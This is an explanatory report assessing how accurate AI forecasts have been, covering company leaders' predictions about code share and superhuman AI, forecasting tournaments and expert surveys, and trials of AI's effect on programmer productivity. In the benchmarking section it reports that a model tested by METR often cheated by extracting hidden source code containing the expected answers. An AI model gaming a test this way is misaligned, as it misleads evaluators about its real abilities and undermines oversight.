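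The filing shows that Claude's share was above 90% in one month, by some internal count, but not when it first passed 90%. If all five figures measured the same thing, that most likely happened between May and September 2026, since Anthropic would probably have said so if the share had already reached 90% in May. That would be 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, or eight to twelve months after his outer deadline. But if a contribution means a set of changes, Claude could have passed 90% of contributions well before it passed 90% of lines of code.

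In October 2025, Greenblatt himself predicted that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the original statement, or by June 2026 at the latest. Judging by the merged-code figures, he may also have been slightly too optimistic.

Amodei's twelve-month prediction, that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code by March 2026, has had less attention. Anthropic's figures for January and May suggest that it wasn't, even at Anthropic, although some engineers there had stopped writing code by hand.

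### Why a share of code is not a measure of productivity

Programmers do more than type, and some lines of code are worth more than others, so even if AI writes 90% of the code, it doesn't follow that each programmer does ten times as much.

Suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 28 deciding what to build, testing it and talking to colleagues. AI then writes 90% of the code, which cuts the time spent writing code by 90%. The same work now takes 29.2 hours, so productivity rises by 37%. If checking the AI's code takes another four hours a week, the gain drops to about 20%. The gain could also be much larger if AI takes on some of the other 28 hours of work, but the share of code written by AI wouldn't measure that either.

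AI's share of code can also rise when it writes code that nobody would have bothered to write before. A team that used to write 1,000 lines a month could still write those by hand and have AI add 9,000 lines for minor tools and charts. AI's share would be 90%, but the team would have gained only those tools and charts. For this sort of reason, Greenblatt guessed that a true 90% share at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive. One of his readers would have been surprised if they were less than four times as productive.

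Patel made the related point to Amodei that compilers, which turn the code people write into machine instructions, already write all of the final software in a sense. Amodei agreed, and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He described a series of harder milestones, from AI writing all the lines, to AI doing 90% and then all of an engineer's present tasks, to a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Separating the claims this way is useful and matches the caveats in his original answer, but it also makes the forecast less impressive than it sounded to many people in March 2025.

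Counting lines per engineer has the same problem. Anthropic conceded in its June 2026 essay on self-improvement that its figure of eight times as many lines per engineer per day was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Four months later, Anthropic reported in its prospectus that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Either Anthropic counted something different in the filing or the volume of code grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that productivity rose that much.

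Anthropic also published a more relevant figure in September 2026, when it said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). "Leads" needs a definition too, but the gap between 26% and 90% suggests that much of the work is not writing code. Trials that time programmers with and without AI are better evidence of productivity than any of these shares.

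### Musk's dates for superhuman AI

In April 2024, Elon Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that he guessed AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2024). *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* (Marcus) quotes part of his reasoning. He thought the computing hardware coming into use was growing tenfold at least every nine months, and that there were many software breakthroughs as well. At that rate, there would be well over 100 times as much hardware by his deadline. He did not explain in that passage why this would be enough to make AI smarter than any human.

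Gary Marcus offered to bet against Elon Musk, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had made a similar challenge two years earlier in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Such bets are useful even to people with no money on them, because the two sides have to agree in advance on what counts as winning.

At the end of 2025, jessicata rated Musk's forecast "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. The best models could by then beat almost anyone at competitive programming but still failed at some tasks that most adults find easy. Musk hadn't specified whether "smarter than any one human" meant better at most things, at everything or on average, and the forecast would be correct only under a very generous interpretation.

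In 2025, Musk gave another date, saying that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure". He defined his term more clearly and was much more confident than before, so the forecast should count more heavily against him if it hasn't come true by the end of 2026.

In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would match or exceed people in nearly every kind of purely digital work by the end of 2027, The Free Press Journal reported. He made an exception for physical work, or "shaping atoms". The article's list of fields, from coding and research to accounting and customer support, comes from a summary circulating on X, so anyone scoring the prediction would want his original post. They would also have to choose which people to compare AI with, since a system that is better than the average accountant may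 still be worse than the best one.

Musk's predicted date was about 20 months away in April 2024 and about 16 months away in August 2026. If he was describing roughly the same event, it came only four months closer in 28 months. The later forecast is also narrower, since it leaves out physical work. Someone who always predicts an event within a year or two will eventually be right, and that last forecast will look impressive if nobody remembers the earlier ones.

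The next date could still be right. AI was far more capable in August 2026 than in April 2024, and 16 months is a long time at the present pace. *Elon Musk's vision of the future*, an assessment from the business school CEIBS, concludes that Musk is often perceptive about whether something will happen but too optimistic about when. That seems a fair summary of the familiar cases, but it is an overall impression rather than a count.

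### Driverless cars

Of Musk's predictions, those about self-driving cars have the longest track record. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure", the same words he later used about superintelligence. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in Austin, Texas, using a small number of cars with an employee on board. Fortune lists other missed dates, including those for the Cybertruck, which came more than two years late, and a flight to Mars that Musk had first promised by 2024.

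Other companies did this sooner. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in parts of several American and Chinese cities, though most cities still have none.

Musk's record looks worse if his statements were forecasts about Tesla's business than if they were forecasts about the technology. He was wrong about the business by at least five years, and an investor who relied on him in 2019 would have expected revenue that did not come. He was also much too early about the technology, but a driverless taxi did exist by the end of 2020, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from Tesla's delays that such cars were a fantasy.

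A much less famous forecast, by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, was more accurate. In September 2012, he said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2017, Waymo began giving rides to selected members of the public around Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel in case of trouble. Brin's forecast was correct if those supervised rides count. Otherwise, it was about three years too optimistic.

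### Altman's forecast about agents

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. If we read "may" as "likely", we can check the two predictions separately.

The first agents did join the workforce, at least in software. The best evidence for Altman's forecast comes from a competitor of OpenAI. In January 2026, Cherny said that he had written no code by hand for more than two months, and that he had submitted 22 and 27 sets of changes on two consecutive days, all written by Claude. But the forecast was easy to meet because it was only about the "first" agents, and a few at a few companies would be enough.

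The claim about companies' output is harder to support for 2025. Most firms in the McKinsey survey of that period reported no tangible effect on earnings. Earnings aren't the same as output, but a large change in output would normally affect them. In early 2026, Patel told Amodei that people were starting many projects with AI, but that he saw no great wave of new software. Altman seems to have been right about the arrival of agents but to have expected their effects too soon, except perhaps at the companies that make them.

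Some of Altman's forecasts are too vague to score. According to Fortune, he has said he can "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future". The percentage makes the forecast sound precise, but he named no year, and he said only that he could imagine this outcome, so he wouldn't be wrong if it never happened.

### Forecasts that were right or too cautious

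In the same interview as the 90% forecast, Amodei said that Anthropic might reach "ASL-3" that year. This is the level in the company's safety rules for models that could help an unskilled person make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic put the corresponding protections in place for a new model, saying it could no longer rule out the danger. This rarely mentioned forecast came true within three months, though it was hedged and Anthropic itself judged the outcome.

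OpenAI was too cautious about scientific discovery, even though it wanted investors' money. In a forecast that jessicata collected in 2025, the company expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI systems made significant discoveries about two years ahead of that schedule, solving some of the best-known open problems in mathematics in 2026.

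Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so he seems to have been about right, although he did not specify how reliable they had to be.

Amodei was also too cautious about his own company's sales. In early 2026 he told Patel that revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. If tenfold growth had continued, the annual rate would have reached about $40 billion by mid-August. The accounts Anthropic filed that autumn imply revenue of about $17 billion for the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. Growth slowed that quarter after speeding up in the spring. A company preparing to sell shares may also benefit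 from a modest forecast that it can then beat.

Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations about an older success. Around 2019, he said, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years models would help people code and earn billions of dollars. They may well have, but anyone scoring his predictions should look for a document from 2019 before counting this one, because people remember their good predictions better than their bad ones.

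### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI systems to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It said these systems would have intellectual capabilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". They would also be able to use every interface available to someone doing digital work, reason through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. As of early December 2026, the forecast is still pending.

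The forecast that AI will match Nobel laureates by early 2027 is more specific than most forecasts of AGI, but people can dispute what matching a laureate means. Laureates are famous for discoveries that took years. A commenter on jessicata's list read the forecast as promising only that AI could do what a laureate can do in some hours, days or perhaps weeks. Both sides could still agree on a test. They might take "early 2027" to end on 31 March, ask laureates in ten disciplines to set problems that need a week's work, and have other laureates grade the answers without knowing which came from AI.

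Amodei has given other dates for much the same thing. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would take two years, three years or "maybe four", and put his confidence at 70% or 80%. The deadline could therefore be as late as March 2029. His dates for software engineering also vary. According to Nolan, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of it from start to finish. Within a few weeks he told Patel that end-to-end coding would take one or two years.

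There may be good reasons for each of these dates, but a critic could accurately quote the earliest and a supporter the latest. Greenblatt worried in 2025 that if powerful AI did not arrive by early 2027, Anthropic would admit the missed prediction late or not at all. With so many versions of the prediction, Anthropic would find it easy to avoid admitting a miss.

Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced an "imminent" acceleration in November 2026. That acceleration wouldn't show whether the forecast was right either, because research could speed up before any model matched Nobel laureates in most disciplines.

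### How to score a record fairly

As with earlier technologies, a fair scorer lists forecasts without regard to how they turned out. For AI, the list might include every dated forecast in interviews and essays by the heads of the five largest AI companies in 2025. That would include the forecast about safety levels as well as the one about code, along with any repeated forecasts. If someone says "next year" every year for ten years and only the last forecast comes true, they have one hit and nine misses, but the nine misses reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress, so the scorer can report both counts.

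The next step is to write the criteria, preferably with help from someone who expects the forecasts to succeed and someone who expects them to fail, and early enough that neither knows the outcome. Speakers can do much to define the criteria themselves. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta, and added, "And I don't mean autocomplete." He specified which code he meant and ruled out the easiest way to inflate the number, although Meta would still have to supply the figure.

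A forecaster's confidence matters too. Greenblatt reckoned that Amodei's "three to six months" implied about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A sceptic who gave failure an 80% chance would have assigned the actual outcome about 2.3 times the probability Amodei did, an advantage of 1.2 "bits", where each bit is a doubling. Greenblatt estimated his own advantage at a little over one bit. That is a modest penalty for Amodei, which is appropriate for one miss by someone who was only fairly confident. If Amodei had been 95% sure, the same sceptic would have gained four bits.

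To separate wrong forecasts from late ones, a record needs to show both whether the event happened by the deadline and when it eventually happened, if it has. An event that happens late still counts as a missed deadline. If Amodei's forecast is read as referring to merged code, it missed its September 2025 deadline, but what it predicted probably happened between May and September 2026. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis missed its 2020 deadline, and the event still hasn't happened.

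A forecast's timing and its direction both matter, because people use forecasts for different purposes. A firm that stopped hiring programmers in March 2025 because of what Amodei said would have been short of staff for a year or more. A student choosing a four-year degree that month would have been better off believing him than someone who thought AI would never write most of the code. But lateness can't always be excused, because no forecast would ever fail if the forecaster could always have more time.

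Existing scorecards fall well short of this. The most careful one described here, published every year since 2023 by Taylor (jessicata), covers only 11 forecasts about 2025. She rated one correct, one partly correct and nine false or mostly false. Only two of the 11 came from heads of AI companies. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so the results don't give a failure rate for AI leaders or any other group. One of the nine was her own forecast, which underestimated AI by predicting that a word puzzle would remain too hard for it.

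Her verdicts also don't record whether a forecast came true after its deadline. One contributor, Aidan McLau, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. She correctly marked that false. AI solved one in 2026, though with a newer kind of model, and the list doesn't show how close he came. The sceptic Gary Marcus made the list's only correct forecast, that no AI system would manage more than four of a set of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025. Anyone who rechecks McLau's forecast in 2026 should also recheck those ten tasks.

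## How accurate have independent forecasters been about AI?

Since 2022, forecasters outside the AI companies have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, and people with excellent general forecasting records have been further off than specialists. Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a shorter and more mixed record. The evidence on these forecasters' accuracy is better than the evidence on company leaders', because the people who run forecasting tournaments and surveys usually write the questions in advance and grade all of them.

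### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in one of these fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The evidence that their skill lasts comes from questions about geopolitics, so it was unclear how well that skill would carry over to AI.

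By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them asked how well AI would do on difficult tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
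| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we multiply each group's four probabilities together, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', an advantage of six bits on the scale Greenblatt used for Amodei's forecast. That exaggerates the difference in skill because the four outcomes had much the same cause, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about all four.

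Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters did about as well as experts forecasting in their own fields. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, the typical one of whom would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants.

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to cost much less than it did.

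### Why simple rules did as well as people

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The next few years are usually not very different from the last few, but someone who knows a subject well can always think of reasons why they might be.

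A few years without a rare event can make a rule that gives such events very low probabilities look better than it is. For example, if none of 30 rare events happens, a rule that gives each one a 1% chance scores about 1.8 bits better in total than a person who gives each one 5%. But if a 31st event of the same kind does happen, the rule scores 2.3 bits worse than the person on that question and falls behind overall.

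The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend line. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions, so it could do little for the AI questions, where both groups tended to err in the same direction.

The comparison with simple rules covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted AI's progress. Extrapolating also requires choosing a trend, and UUNET's executives chose a rate of growth that had already ended.

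### AI researchers' forecasts in 2016 and 2022

Surveys of AI researchers go back further than the tournament. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in 2023 and found that the researchers had predicted dates that were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and had named the right year for the history essay.

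Grace put the same questions to about 740 researchers in the summer of 2022, most of whom had not taken part before. This time nine milestones came earlier than the researchers predicted and none came later. Five of the nine arrived with ChatGPT, three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. Some of the others had already happened before the survey. AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted this would happen in 2027.

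AI researchers probably didn't understand AI much better in 2016 than in 2022. Alexander suggests that people asked about a hard problem may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, say six, whatever the date, and that this happened to give good answers in 2016. The evidence partly supports him, since the typical predicted date became three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would not have changed if researchers had been thinking of a fixed date and had learned nothing new, and it would have become six years later if they had only been thinking of a number of years away.

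The wording of the questions also strongly affected the answers. In 2016, Grace asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, the median was 2138. These are nearly the same event, so the 77-year difference suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

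### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The best recent result for independent forecasters comes from a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes explainers and a newsletter about AI. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people what AI would do by the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

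| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
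| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% soon afterwards, and people who answered late could start from there. Still, predicting the score to within one percentage point a year ahead is good forecasting, even from a starting point of 24%.

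On Cybench, some participants who explained their answers had ignored the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, which might suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecast was too high. Some participants reasoned that companies train specifically for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI found both arguments sound but couldn't fully explain why scores had stopped near 81%.

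The largest error was about revenue. The survey gave the companies' starting revenue as $4.7 billion, an outdated figure; it was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even a threefold rise from $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

These forecasters were independent only in the sense that most of them probably had no large financial stake in the answers. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they already followed AI closely. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in the field by their own account, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If AI stalls, people like this could lose credibility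 and perhaps their careers. They were more optimistic about AI's progress than almost anyone, yet they forecast only about half of the revenue the companies went on to earn.

### The State of AI Report's record

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades all of them, including the forgettable ones. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The latest batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

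The 48% rate is hard to interpret because the forecasts don't come with probabilities. It would be excellent if each event had a one-in-five chance and poor if the events were nearly certain. According to the report itself, most of its predictions concerned unlikely events, but nobody recorded at the time how unlikely they were.

Its authors also grade their own predictions, and they have a stake in AI. Nathan Benaich, who leads the report, runs Air Street Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI companies, and Ian Hogarth, who co-wrote the early editions, was also an investor. The report explains each grade, so readers can check the scoring for favouritism, but not the choice of predictions.

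The investors were not obviously better at forecasting investment than other topics. Among forecasts up to 2024, those about investment scored 38%, with half credit for partly correct forecasts, while those about companies' products and behaviour scored 75%. There were only four investment forecasts, so the difference may be luck. One of the later misses was a prediction that investment in humanlike robots would trail off, a mistake you would not expect from someone promoting the sector.

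Many of the missed predictions came true later, as happened with the AI leaders' predictions. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The authors marked that as a miss when the year was up, but it came true soon afterwards.

### Two forecasts by a standing panel of experts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its 339 experts included highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds work on AI risk, provided part of the funding.

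In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Two months later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

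Several panelists gave low estimates because they read the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award, as ruling out the early dates however good AI became. Others thought the problems needed a kind of creativity that current AI lacked.

The panelists also differed over whom to believe. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. The solution came about two months after the end of Hassabis's range,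 though from a rival company. In this case, discounting Hassabis's claim because he, unlike the president, had a commercial interest in AI would have made a forecast worse.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Most of the progress the panel expected by December had happened before the survey ended.

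### What people expected in 2026

In the same spring survey, experts and superforecasters estimated when a broad version of AGI would arrive. In August, Anthropic asked its staff and the public about a single ability. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) published the results in October in *The AI expectations gap*.

| Who answered | What they forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts | The year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
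| Superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 |
| Anthropic staff | Whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| US adults | The same | 39% expect it |

The two surveys in the table covered different events, so the table doesn't show that Anthropic's staff expect by 2030 what independent experts expect around 2050. A Nobel-level discovery requires AI to do one very difficult thing. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good solicitor or too expensive to replace one, so someone could reasonably expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI around 2050.

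The panel's answers also differ in form, because its dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 on the same condition. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs and include the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the chance is 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. AGI then becomes more likely than not sometime in the late 2050s.

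Anthropic's figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every adult's estimate of the chance of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 45% to 55%, the share who say they expect one might rise from 0% to 100%. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 39% and 91% how far apart the two groups' probabilities are.

The samples differ too. Park's Korean summary (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes the methods. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff and did not weight their answers. The adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded the 12% to 21% who did so, depending on the question. If 15% had chosen it on the Nobel question, the 39% would be about 33% of everyone asked. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late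 September, the figure had risen to 44%. OpenAI's announcement of its Navier–Stokes result between the two surveys may partly explain the rise.

Anthropic's staff had a large financial stake, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and they use its models every day. Even without those influences, they would lean optimistic because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to join an AI company. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The gap could reflect better tools, more suitable work or a rosier view of their own product.

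A stake in AI doesn't always produce such a gap. Murphy and colleagues found that in the LEAP panel's first three surveys, people working in industry gave much the same forecasts as economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. But LEAP's industry group is broader than the staff of one leading AI company.

Independent surveys can also misreport what their own participants believe. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, points out that the experts had instead forecast the percentage of panelists who would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. An expert who thought rapid progress impossible could still have answered 23%, if certain that 23% of the panel would wrongly choose "rapid". Journalists who quoted the 23% as a probability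 would have been repeating Murphy and colleagues' error.

### Do outsiders underestimate AI and overestimate its effects?

Many people think outsiders underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much it will change society. Most of the record since 2022 fits the first claim. The exceptions include the forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified and the near-perfect forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, all made by people who already expected fast progress.

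Early forecasts about AI were often too optimistic, even though most of the leading forecasters were academics with grants to win but little to sell. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old predictions and concluded that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion in science. Muehlhauser thinks the failure of such forecasts taught later researchers to be careful. They may have become too cautious, which would help explain why the 2022 survey erred in the opposite direction.

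There is little support for the second half of the view. The AI Digest's forecasters did overestimate public concern, but the measure counted only people who named technology as the most important problem facing the country, and people can worry about AI without doing that. In a recent Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 9% were more excited than concerned (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The same forecasters underestimated revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, which it did in 2025.

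Revenue is an imperfect measure of social effects because it shows what customers pay rather than what they get. The panel's forecasts about work would be a better test. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Nobody can grade that forecast yet, but trials of AI at work may settle part of the question sooner. For now, the claim that outsiders overestimate AI's social effects is mostly a guess. The tournament's forecasts about carbon capture and hydrogen give it a little support if forecasters tend to overestimate progress that depends on building and paying for large amounts of equipment.

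### Short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts

Knowing who was right about 2025 gives little help in deciding whom to believe about 2050. The tournament's organisers found that the correlations between participants' short-term scores and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later.

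Part of the reason may be statistical. Participants in the tournament answered the same 38 questions, few of them about AI, and groups of participants differed little in accuracy. Such small differences would make a real connection between accuracy and long-term views hard to detect.

People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They differ mainly on how well a high benchmark score reflects an AI's ability to do real work, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about AI in 2050.

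But short-term misses should change some long-term forecasts. Four large underestimates in a row weaken the case of someone who expects AGI in 2080 because AI progresses slowly. Superforecasters do seem to have responded to the misses. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, those who answered both times raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts did. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9 on that scale, where electricity is an 8 and farming is a 9.

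The tournament's next answers are due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, though only five domain experts answered. If Bostrom has said so, the experts will have given it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the difference between the superforecasters' 99% and the experts' 91% will be too small to show who understood AI better.

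## What do independent tests show about AI's effect on work?

Independent tests suggest that AI now saves programmers time, but nobody has a reliable measure of how much. In a careful trial in early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. A second trial later that year suggested a speed-up, but by then many programmers didn't want to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI. The evidence on jobs and national output is older and more mixed. Some of the most informative recent evidence comes from inside AI companies, which can decide how much of it outsiders are allowed to publish.

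### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Whether a model can do a fixed set of tasks | Whether it saves anyone time in a real job |
| Randomised trial | Whether AI caused a change for the people and tasks in the trial | The effect on other people, other tasks and later models |
| Survey of firms or workers | What people think AI has done for them | Whether they are right |
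| Payroll or tax records | What happened to jobs, hours and pay | Why it happened, unless there is a good comparison group |
| National productivity statistics | How fast output per hour is growing | How much of the growth comes from AI |

Benchmark results can depend on the tester's judgment. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures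 a robust measurement.

A model can also get the highest benchmark scores and still not do a job well enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. The tasks came from one small employer, which also graded the results, but they are closer to a job than most benchmarks are.

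### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial of AI at work is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR. They recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to write. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

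Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks in total, averaging two hours each, and reported their times. When AI was allowed, they could still choose not to use it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from early 2025.

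The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, which would shorten a two-hour task to about 91 minutes. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, or about 143 minutes for the same task. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine-learning experts.

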